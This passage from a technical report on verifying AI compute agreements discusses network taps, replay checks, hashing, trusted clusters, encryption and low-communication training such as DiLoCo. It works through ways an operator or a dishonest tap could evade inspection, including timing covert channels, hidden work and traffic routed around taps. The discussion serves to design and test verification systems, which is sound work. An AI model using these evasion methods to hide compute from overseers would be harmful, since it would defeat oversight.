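The differences are tiny at first, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

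For this reason, a replay shouldn't generate the answer again. The inspector can instead give the model the prompt and the recorded answer, and check what the model would have produced next at each position. This also lets the chips process all the tokens in parallel, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating them one by one.

A replay must reproduce the original data exactly to match its hash. If one of the 25 million numbers in the gradient chunk differs in its last bit, the check fails just as it would if the data were entirely different. An operator that has kept the original data avoids this problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the prompts and answers from inference adds no more than about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. But an operator can't keep all the traffic between chips, so it would have to regenerate the sampled tensors exactly.

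### Storing the sampled tensors

The simplest remedy is for the tap to keep the samples themselves, as Cankaya suggests. The trusted cluster can then compare the numbers directly and allow for small differences.

Cankaya's proposed sampling rate for a unit of 256 chips, about 20 gigabits per second, would fill 216 terabytes a day. The inspector doesn't need that much, since 3,200 gradient chunks come to only about 320 gigabytes. It would be better to store only as many random samples as the trusted cluster can replay. However, these samples would need much stricter protection than a log of hashes, because unlike the hashes, they contain the operator's secrets.

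### Reproducing every bit

The alternative is to make the replay exact. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested this with two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips of the same type, as long as the chip type, software, number format, division of the model and batch size stayed the same.

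The one exception came from atomic additions, in which parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these only in some kernels for models with weights compressed to integers, and switching to another kernel solved the problem.

An operator could therefore make inference reproducible by recording a few technical details. Most of them stay constant, and the batch size adds one number per pass through the model. The trusted cluster may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU, and it reproduced their intermediate results exactly. Most of these tests covered individual parts of a model with 4 billion weights, though one covered a complete pass.

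Engineers can also write kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya reports that an earlier version reduced speed by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models' kernels. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating with integers, since integer additions give the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow.

There is less evidence for training. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and an exact replay of the gradient chunk would also have to reproduce the order of additions across up to 128 copies. Such a replay is possible in principle, since Baker and colleagues note that Google trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. But that system used TPUs, and GPU software often runs faster by adding numbers in no fixed order.

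### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the replay will differ from the original, so they measure whether the differences are larger than rounding alone would produce. Their first method, Token-DiFR, needs only the text of the answers.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator with a known starting value, the seed. If the inspector uses the same seed, the noise is identical, so any disagreement about the token must come from the scores. For each token, the method calculates

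**difference = highest total in the replay − total of the recorded token in the replay**

The difference is zero if the replay would have picked the same token, small if two tokens were almost tied, and large if the recorded token was implausible. The inspector averages the difference over many tokens and compares the average with values from runs known to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. They also made unauthorised changes, such as compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run. The method distinguished this compression from honest inference almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the KV cache with less precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

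The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal activations, reduced to a few numbers per token. It detected the 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, since anyone can feed existing text to a model and record genuine activations.

This second method seems well suited to taps, because the traffic between chips already contains activations. An inspector with stored samples could compare them directly, without relying on the operator to calculate a fingerprint. Nobody seems to have tested this on captured traffic.

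Both methods work best if the trusted cluster uses the same hardware and software as the operator. For the 30-billion-weight model, even an honest operator's results differed enough between two types of GPU that the standard version of Token-DiFR missed the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. On matching hardware, it detected all the changes within a few thousand tokens.

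For training, Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. A statistical comparison might therefore work for gradients too, but DiFR covers only inference.

If the inspector sets the tolerance so that 1% of honest checks fail, 3,200 checks of an honest operator will produce about 32 false alarms. A looser tolerance would reduce these but make cheating harder to detect. Cankaya points out that the tolerated differences could also hide unreported work, such as extra requests that the operator adds to a batch. An exact replay could expose these requests because the larger batch often changes the rounding, but it wouldn't always work. Batch size made no difference to the results when the model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Some neighbouring batch sizes also gave identical results when the model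 generated tokens, though this became rarer as the texts grew longer.

### Filling the memory with known data

Baker and colleagues suggest an additional check that doesn't depend on replay. A tap that can also send data would fill most of the cluster's memory with random numbers, or with the weights of a declared model, and later retrieve them. Memory full of known data has little room for an undeclared model. Random numbers are useful because the operator can't compress them.

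The operator could keep data that should be in a GPU's memory somewhere else and fetch it when asked. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, address this by measuring how long the GPU takes to answer challenges. They placed random data in a GPU's memory and sent it challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes. Each challenge contained a new random value, which the GPU had to combine with the stored data in a hash that required many scattered reads from memory. The operator can't prepare the answer in advance, and fetching the data from outside the GPU causes a measurable delay.

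The delay can be large because an H100 reads its own memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second but receives data from the rest of the server at no more than about 64 gigabytes per second. Reading 40 gigabytes would take 12 milliseconds from its own memory and over 600 from elsewhere in the server. Even so, Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proofs. Their method also can't show whether another GPU of the same type answered the challenge.

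The check has to cover nearly all the memory to be of much use. If it left 5% unchecked on each of the 16,384 chips in the Llama 3 run, the unchecked memory would total 65 terabytes. Training a model the size of the Llama 3 model takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or about 6.5 terabytes, to store the weights, gradients and the training algorithm's records. Spreading the model so thinly across the chips would make training slow, but there would be enough memory to do it.

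An honest operator also needs free memory to work. Sixteen H100s running the 405-billion-weight model have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 810. The software uses much of the rest for the KV cache, which changes constantly and which the inspector can't predict. The check is therefore easiest to use on chips the operator says are idle.

### What a match leaves open

A match between the captured traffic and the declaration shows that the declared work ran, but not that it was the only work. Even if the inspector could explain every captured byte, the chips might have done other work between transmissions without sending anything over the tapped links. The memory check leaves less room for such work but doesn't rule it out.

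Timing can further narrow the estimate of how much undeclared work the chips could have done. If a training step took 6.9 seconds according to the tap, but the declared work needs only 6.2 seconds in a replay on the same number of chips, about 10% of the chips' time is unexplained. The chips may have done undeclared work in that time, but they may also have been waiting for data or running inefficient software. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could estimate the best efficiency achievable in practice and help the operator reach it, which would leave less time unexplained. Power sensors could provide an independent estimate of how much work the chips did in total.

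This accounting works only if the operator can't fill the gaps with work that never ran. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code with useless calculations that the chips actually skipped. Inspectors could look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be harder to detect.

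## Keeping the operator's secrets and trusting the tap

The traffic an inspector wants to check contains the operator's most valuable secrets. If the inspector works for a rival state, the operator will want to be sure that only the agreed evidence leaves the building. The inspector will want assurance that the operator hasn't tampered with that evidence.

### What readable traffic would reveal

The operator's worst loss would be the model itself. In the Llama 3 run, the chips exchanged the model's updated weights at the end of each training step, in 16,384 chunks of about 25 million weights each. An inspector who could read 3,200 of those chunks would have about a fifth of the model.

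Inference traffic would reveal what users wrote. In the first layer of a model like Llama 3, each token's values in the KV cache depend only on that token. An inspector who had the relevant weights could calculate the values for all roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, match each captured entry to its token and read the text.

Gradients are harder to read because each one combines the effects of many tokens, but *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that they can still expose training data. The attack starts with random data, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until its gradient matches the real one. It recovered short sentences and up to eight small images at a time. Later attacks work better on language models. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) recovered batches of up to 128 texts exactly.

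That method wouldn't work on a large training run, because the batch must have fewer tokens than the number of activations the model uses to represent each token. For Llama 3 the limit would be 16,384 tokens, but each copy of the model added up the gradients of 131,072 tokens before sending anything. Today's largest runs probably also exceed the limit by a wide margin. Fine-tuning on a few short texts would be more exposed. Even a large batch leaks some information, because the part of the gradient for the input vocabulary is zero for every token that isn't in the batch.

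The volume of traffic alone reveals design choices that developers often keep secret. Each chip in the Llama 3 example sent 18.8 gigabytes of gradients and weights per step. For each weight, it sent about four bytes of gradient and two bytes of updated weight, so dividing by six gives 3.1 billion weights per chip. If flow records show that 128 chips hold one copy of the model, the model has about 400 billion weights. The length of a step and the number of chips then give a rough estimate of the training budget.

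### Sending hashes instead of data

Cankaya's system overview rules out sending confidential data off the site, even in encrypted form. The inspector receives only hashes.

Nobody can reverse a good hash, but an inspector can guess the content, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Cankaya and colleagues consider chatbot answers that leave the data centre one token at a time. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and the rest of each packet is predictable, each packet has only 200,000 possible hashes. The inspector could calculate them all in advance and read every answer.

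Hashing more text at once makes guessing harder. With v plausible choices for each of n tokens, the inspector has to try up to

**vⁿ combinations**

A specialised chip of the kind used for Bitcoin mining can calculate about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. That isn't enough to try every sequence of four tokens if each token could be any of the 200,000. Real text is more predictable, so Cankaya and colleagues also consider 1,000 plausible choices per token. The chip could then try every six-token sequence and about half of the seven-token ones. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least 10 tokens together, or hashing 100 packets at a time.

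Hashing 100 packets is much safer. If a language model could narrow each token down to ten choices, a hundred tokens would still leave 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, while ten tokens would leave only 10 billion, which the chip could try in a fraction of a millisecond.

Longer pieces don't help if the inspector already has the file, such as a published dataset or model. Unpredictable details in the hashed data, like time stamps, would prevent guessing here too, but Cankaya and colleagues note that operators might drop them to save storage. Longer pieces also make each check require more computation. In the extreme case of one hash for a month of traffic, the trusted cluster would have to replay the whole month. Gradients are hardly at risk, since nobody could guess 25 million numbers.

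A dishonest tap could leak secrets even if every hash it sent was correct. For example, it could delay each hash by one of 1,000 distinguishable intervals. Each delay would convey about 10 bits, so at one hash per second the tap could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 26 seconds. Cankaya would therefore fix the order of the hashes to match the original traffic and deliver them in batches at set times. In the system overview, the tap doesn't send time stamps, because their last digits could carry a message. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive. If a tap records only random samples, its choice of samples could also carry a message, so the two sides would have to generate the random numbers jointly.

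The number of hashes in a batch can still show how busy a link was, if each hash covers a fixed amount of data. Taking the same number of samples in every interval would avoid this.

### Analysing the data in a jointly secured cluster

Replay requires the original data, so the computers in the trusted cluster handle model weights and users' conversations. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The overview proposes at least three small groups of computers from different supply chains, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They sit inside the operator's data centre with no connection to other networks. Every group receives the same data, and a result leaves only if they all agree. The result contains as little information as possible, such as only the hashes of data that broke the rules.

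The AI chips that do the heavy calculations don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but withholds the result that the operator claimed, then compares their output with that result itself. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed result.

One leak remains even in this design. If the inspector's computer deliberately gives a wrong answer, the groups disagree and no result comes out, which gives the inspector one bit of information. The timing of the failure could reveal more. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum rate of such failures and investigate when the cluster exceeds it.

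Baker and colleagues also consider a cluster outside the data centre. The inspector would supply and run the computers, while the operator would control the room around them, block radio signals and check that nobody carries data out. A shared site means fewer places to guard, but the operator's data has to travel there. Cankaya cites a precedent from arms control called CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements of nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a yes or no, a far simpler task than replaying an AI model.

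Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the cluster. They let the operator prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take the GPU about 30 days. The proofs also use integer arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

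### Trusting the tap without sharing its chips

The operator needs to know that the tap contains no hidden functions. One way to establish this is for both sides to vet its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that both sides examine. The operator would oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. Programmable chips are harder to sabotage because, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, an attacker at the factory can't know what circuit the chips will later contain.

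Vetting might still miss a well-made backdoor. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya says arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

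The alternative is for the operator to watch everything the tap sends:

1. The inspector's tap hashes the captured data and sends the hash down an optical fibre.
2. A passive splitter on this fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal.
3. The operator hashes its own copy of the captured data and checks that the results match.
4. A device that the operator controls converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and sends it on at a set time. This removes any message hidden in the timing or in variations of the light.
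5. Another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the inspector's equipment, which checks that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

A Chinese inspector could therefore install a Chinese-made tap in an American data centre, and the American operator could check it with American chips. Both sides would have to trust only the splitters and one-way optical components, which contain no logic. A basic splitter is simple enough to inspect under a microscope.

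If the operator compares the hashes only after the hashes have left, a dishonest tap could leak something before anyone notices. But the comparison would then give the operator evidence of the attack. Cankaya assumes that both sides want to avoid getting caught, so the risk of discovery should deter them.

Step 3 is harder for traffic between chips than for external traffic, which the operator can store in full. The operator would need a copy of exactly the samples that the tap recorded. Splitting the monitor's weak light in half again would reduce each side's signal by at least 3 dB. With a 90/10 tap, the best laboratory receiver had at most 2.7 dB to spare, so both sides would probably need the more sensitive avalanche photodiodes.

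The operator also has to make sure the inspector can't alter the traffic, for instance to sabotage a training run. A passive splitter only copies light, and one-way components can stop the monitor from sending anything back. An active tap could change the data, so Cankaya suggests the operator place its own passive taps before and after it.

None of this works if the tap has another way to send data. In laboratory tests that Cankaya cites, researchers used radio waves from a computer's memory to transmit about 1,000 bits per second over three metres. At that rate, a hidden transmitter could leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. The inspector faces a similar problem, since an extra cable could carry the operator's traffic around the tap.

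The system overview therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap's cables, and everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Sensors would scan for radio and sound signals, and both sides would inspect random samples of the optical parts. Securing the installation and securing the power supply are still open problems. The splitters remove the need for a shared chip supply chain, but they depend heavily on physical security. Cankaya and colleagues assume that security and don't try to work out how to achieve it.

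### When the links are encrypted

Encryption hides the content of a message but barely changes its length. In the Llama 3 example, the encrypted traffic would still be about 18.8 gigabytes per step, sent at the same times. An inspector could still look for the rhythm of training, but couldn't check the data against the declaration without the keys.

Most of the largest AI systems did not encrypt the links between their chips when Cankaya reviewed the main platforms in April 2026. NVIDIA was the exception and offered encryption for at least NVLink and the storage network. It also encrypts traffic between a GPU and the server's main processor as part of confidential computing, which runs work in a sealed area of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read.

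| Platform | Encryption as of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | Between GPU and main processor, but it slows transfers |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | Faster method between GPU and main processor if both support it; the B200's connection lacks native support |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Probably the earliest generation with full, low-overhead encryption between servers |
| Google TPU, AWS Trainium and Inferentia, AMD Instinct, Cerebras, Groq | None between AI chips |

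Encrypting NVLink makes little difference to optical taps, because NVLink mostly runs over copper, which they can't reach. Encrypting the storage network and the links between servers matters much more.

An inspector's options for checking encrypted traffic depend on who holds the keys. With ordinary encryption, the server usually holds them, so the operator can save each key and pass it to the trusted cluster after the session ends, when the key no longer protects live traffic. The tap would hash the encrypted data, and the trusted cluster would decrypt the samples it needs to check.

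In confidential computing, only the chip holds the keys. If it deletes them at the end of a session, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them, so nobody can decrypt the samples later. An active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the data, but this would be complicated and would probably slow the network. Leaving the tapped links unencrypted is simpler.

That would leave customers who don't trust the operator with less protection. Cankaya argues that taps on the external links could protect them instead, by recording any stolen data as it left the building. But customers would then have to rely on someone noticing the theft, whereas chip-held keys are meant to prevent it.

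### The case for checking inside the chip

Some researchers would build verification on the chip's own security features. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending confidential computing to an entire data centre. The chips would report what code they are running, and outsiders could check the building's security through tamper-evident cameras.

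*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chip could produce such a report. The chip would measure its own activity and sign the result with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the report came from that chip and had not been changed. If this worked reliably, an inspector would have little need to reconstruct the work from network traffic.

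Encryption between chips could also help inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest letting chips exchange data only if they have the right keys, so that whoever issues the keys could limit how many chips work together. They also warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate.

Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the inspector would still have to trust the chip maker. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the key. If China suspected an American chip maker of helping the US government, it couldn't rule out that the company had kept copies of the keys or built in a way to sign false reports.

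Accidental flaws are a problem too. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies, including confidential computing. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security.

On-chip verification therefore seems better suited to a national regulator that trusts the chip maker than to an agreement between rivals. States could use both methods as independent checks, but confidential computing would hide the data the taps need if it ran all the time. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving it off during normal work and turning it on for occasional tests on a small fraction of the chips.

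## Training that sends little data or resembles inference

An inspector watching the network recognises training mainly by the gradients that copies of a model exchange every few seconds. Some newer methods let the copies train for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Developers also improve models by having them generate text and learn from the results, and most of that work is inference.

### How DiLoCo works

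In ordinary data parallelism, all copies of the model hold the same weights after every step. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets them drift apart for a while. The chips form groups, each of which holds at least one copy of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the ideal arrangement as fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. Training then repeats this cycle:

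1. All groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each group compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference, called the outer gradient, is the accumulated change of all H steps.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. Every group updates the starting weights with this average. The update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones, which works better than simply averaging the weights.

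The outer gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange is as large as one in ordinary training. Total traffic falls because the exchanges happen H times less often.

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained language models across eight groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The models were tiny by today's standards, with about 150 million weights.

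### Average and peak traffic

In the Llama 3 example, each chip sends 12.6 gigabytes per step if all values take up two bytes, or about 16 gigabits per second on average. Suppose that each of the 128 copies trained as a separate DiLoCo group with H = 500. Each chip would then send the same 12.6 gigabytes only once every 500 steps of 6.2 seconds, or every 52 minutes:

**12.6 GB / (500 × 6.2 s) ≈ 4.1 MB/s ≈ 33 Mb/s per chip**

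*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that reductions of this size could make it possible to train over ordinary internet connections.

The peak traffic rate doesn't fall with the average. At the full speed of a 400-gigabit link, the exchange takes a quarter of a second, and the link between the groups then carries nothing for 52 minutes. An inspector could easily see such a burst in frequent readings of the switch counters, but it would almost disappear in an hourly average. The peak is also a problem for an operator with slow links. If the link carried only 33 megabits per second per chip, the exchange would take another 52 minutes, and the chips would be idle half the time.

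*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) solves this by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging each fragment at a different step. The groups keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the result a few steps later. With 24 fragments and two steps for each transfer, each chip in the example would send about 0.5 gigabytes about every two minutes. The peak would be about 0.34 gigabits per second, compared with the 16 gigabits per second that DiLoCo would need to finish its exchange within one step.

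A later version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, also lets the groups run at different speeds. Each group sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser waits briefly for slower groups, then continues without them. The team used 24 fragments and H = 24, so each group sends one fragment at every step, which produces a steady stream of small transfers instead of rare bursts.

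Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups. A shortage of power and cooling is another ordinary reason to train this way. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that this shortage is pushing very large clusters beyond single data centres. An inspector therefore couldn't treat low-communication training as a sign of cheating.

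### How large these runs have become

The early results did not carry over perfectly to larger models. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which a model with 1.1 billion weights performed slightly worse than a conventionally trained one when exchanges were 125 steps apart, and worse still when they were 500 steps apart.

Later results are stronger, though with more frequent exchanges. The Google team trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for a conventionally trained model. Mixture-of-experts models also did about as well as conventionally trained ones. But in a test on two types of TPU, the average text score fell from 54.4% to 51.4% when the synchroniser went ahead as soon as one group had reported, then rose to 55.3% when it waited a little longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that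 Decoupled DiLoCo also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with no loss of quality.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run by volunteers over the internet, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. Each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried most of the remainder over to the next round. This made each update about 146 times smaller than if every number were sent in four bytes. Compared with sending such a full update at every step, each group sent about 4,400 times less data.

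| Run | Weights | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 0.15 billion | 8 | 500 | Matched conventional training |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; the conventional LLaMA-2-7B scored 42% after training on twice as much text |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% |
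| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 67% on MMLU; a conventional 65-billion-weight model scored 66% |

The comparisons for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are rough because the models also differed in their training data and methods. A large model isn't necessarily well trained. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from another internet run, scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options.

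Some of the network figures for Covenant-72B are also hard to reconcile. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, after 20 minutes of training. But under their settings, each group had to upload about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds at the 110 megabits per second they assume. The connections may have been faster.

All these runs are far smaller than the largest conventional ones. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 3 took 80 times as many. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) mentions a low-communication method for models of up to 100 billion weights. The evidence so far suggests that model quality is a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2024, at least when exchanges happen every few dozen steps.

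### What an inspector could still see

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between groups. Inside a group, the chips still exchange activations at almost every layer, and if the group holds several copies of the model, those copies still combine their gradients at every step. How much information the inspector loses therefore depends on whether the taps reach inside the groups.

Suppose the Llama 3 run used eight groups of 2,048 chips, with 16 copies of the model in each group. The copies inside each group would still exchange gradients at about 15 gigabits per second per chip, nearly as much as before. Taps between racks could easily capture this traffic, but far less would pass between groups. If each group sent out its outer gradient once every 500 steps, the average would be about 3.7 gigabits per second for the whole group. By Cankaya's estimate, 2,048 chips serving text to users would send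 out about 6 gigabits per second, so the average volume at that boundary would no longer point to training.

The inspector loses the most information when a whole group fits behind links that nobody can tap. In the Covenant-72B run, a group could be a single server, so all of its internal traffic could stay on NVLink. A copy of the Llama 3 model might fit into one NVL72 rack. With one group per rack, matching Meta's 16,384 chips would take 228 groups, but the experiments above used at most 20.

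The exchanges may also bypass the network between the chips. Lidin and colleagues had each group upload its updates to cloud storage, where the others downloaded them. In Google's design, the chips copy their weights to the main processors of their servers, which send them on. An inspector who tapped only the network between the chips could miss both kinds of exchange, and so would also need to tap the storage network and any other path out of the group.

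Random sampling also becomes less effective, because the inspector needs about 500 times as many samples to catch a small undeclared run that sends 500 times less data. Timing may help more than volume here, because fragments of the same size sent between the same groups at regular intervals look very different from users' requests. However, nobody seems to have tested a classifier on them.

Declared low-communication training could be easier to check than conventional training in that a replay may take fewer steps. To replay an outer gradient, the trusted cluster has to repeat only one group's 500 steps, which would take 128 chips about 52 minutes in the Llama 3 example with 128 groups. A conventional gradient may require about 6,400 single-group steps if checkpoints are 100 steps apart. The Google team also built a log that lets engineers replay a run exactly, even though the groups in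 the original run didn't stay in sync. Compression makes a replay harder, because the cluster would also need the remainder that each group carried over from earlier rounds.

### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the text in a large dataset. Developers then usually improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chips that generate the answers then receive the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

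Much of this work is ordinary inference. DeepSeek's servers process prompts about five times as fast as they generate tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it in a prompt. By this rough estimate, a system that trains once on every answer needs five chips to generate text for every three that train. If it discards some answers, it needs a larger share of its chips to generate text.

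Chips that generate text for training exchange the same data as chips that serve users. The main difference is that the training chips keep receiving new weights. In the Llama 3 example, one copy of the model needs at least 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so each chip receives about 51 of the 810 gigabytes of weights in every delivery. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry that in about one second. Deliveries every ten minutes would average 0.7 gigabits per second per chip, well below the rate of some KV cache transfers.

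An inspector would therefore have to look for repeated deliveries of the same size from the chips that train to the chips that generate text. An inference system also loads weights when it starts or when the operator adds capacity, but it loads the same weights each time. If the tap hashed the same part of the model in successive deliveries, the hash would stay the same for an unchanged model but would normally change for a model in training. This test would work only if the tap had access to the content and the operator's software divided the weights the same way each time.

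Chips can also switch between training and inference. Salesforce AI Research's *AutoInfra* describes a training service in which a researcher's program generates text, measures the error, updates the weights and saves the new model. Fine-tuning and inference jobs share one pool of GPUs, and the software moves idle capacity to wherever it is needed. An inspector who labels a group of chips by role might therefore find that the label is wrong later the same day.

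### Fine-tuning, distillation and the limits of a binary label

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. If it changes all the weights, it produces the same traffic as pre-training, but for a much shorter time. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of the amount used to pre-train it. Meta's cluster could have trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on that much text in about an hour and a half, which is too short for methods that collect evidence over a whole day.

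Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. If the added weights were 1% of the model, the gradients would be 100 times smaller, and average traffic in the Llama 3 example would fall from 16 gigabits to about 160 megabits per second per chip.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher only runs inference, so no traffic classifier could tell its work from serving users. A trillion tokens of the teacher's text take up only about 2 terabytes at 17 bits per token, which is enough to distinguish the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Some forms of distillation also use the teacher's score for every possible next token. At two bytes per score, that would be 256 kilobytes for each token of text, and an inspector would be much more likely to notice the transfer.

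In all these cases, a classifier could label every chip correctly and still not answer the inspector's question. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposed agreement that would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. It would allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. The agreement would ban the Llama 3 run and allow Covenant-72B's pre-training under monitoring. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below all the limits. All three are training, so the inspector couldn't tell from the label alone how the agreement treats each one.

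The rule would also have to specify which operations count toward the limit. In the reinforcement learning example, five eighths of the chips generate text. If the limit covered only the work that changes the weights, a developer could use much more computation to develop a model than the stated limit. If it also covered generating the text, the inspector would need to know how the operator used the text, which traffic patterns can't show. The inspector would have to check the declaration, or use storage taps to see whether a training job later read the same text. A binary label is enough for a site where the rules forbid all training, including fine-tuning.

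### Capping the data rate between pods

An inspector could cap the data rate between pods instead of interpreting the traffic. The cap would be high enough for the tokens that inference sends in and out of a pod, but too low for the gradients or activations that pods must exchange to train a model together.

The idea has two main versions. Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build chips in fixed sets, with each chip able to exchange data quickly only within its set. Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network equipment, which would also work with existing chips. A physical switch would allow either normal speed or a very low one, and inspectors and security cameras would monitor its position. The states could adjust this cap as technology changes, but a state that left the agreement could also remove it quickly. The encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues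 suggest could serve the same purpose.

Scher and Thiergart work out an example for pods of 128 chips, each large enough for one copy of the Llama 3 model:

- **Gradients.** In each step of 6.2 seconds, a pod sends about 810 gigabytes to a central server and receives the same amount back. This comes to 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, about half as much as in a ring all-reduce.
- **Tokens.** A pod that processes prompts takes in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits each, they come to 85 kilobytes per second.

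Sending gradients therefore takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as sending tokens. To allow for low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart assume that a pod could exchange gradients 100 times less often and also compress them 100-fold. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest capping the whole pod at 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which would slow even this kind of training by a factor of about 105. At that speed, a run that took Meta's cluster 67 days would take about 19 years. A single pod would need about 23 years on its own, so connecting 128 of them would hardly be worthwhile.

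Low-communication training has reduced the gap between gradient and token traffic from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150, but the cap still falls between the two. Covenant-72B's settings are less extreme than those Scher and Thiergart assumed. In the Llama 3 example, its settings would require each pod to upload about 11 gigabytes every 30 steps, or 60 megabytes per second. If the same compression worked with 500 steps between exchanges, uploads would fall to 3.6 megabytes per second, and the cap would slow training by a factor of only 29. No run described here has combined that compression with 500 steps between exchanges.

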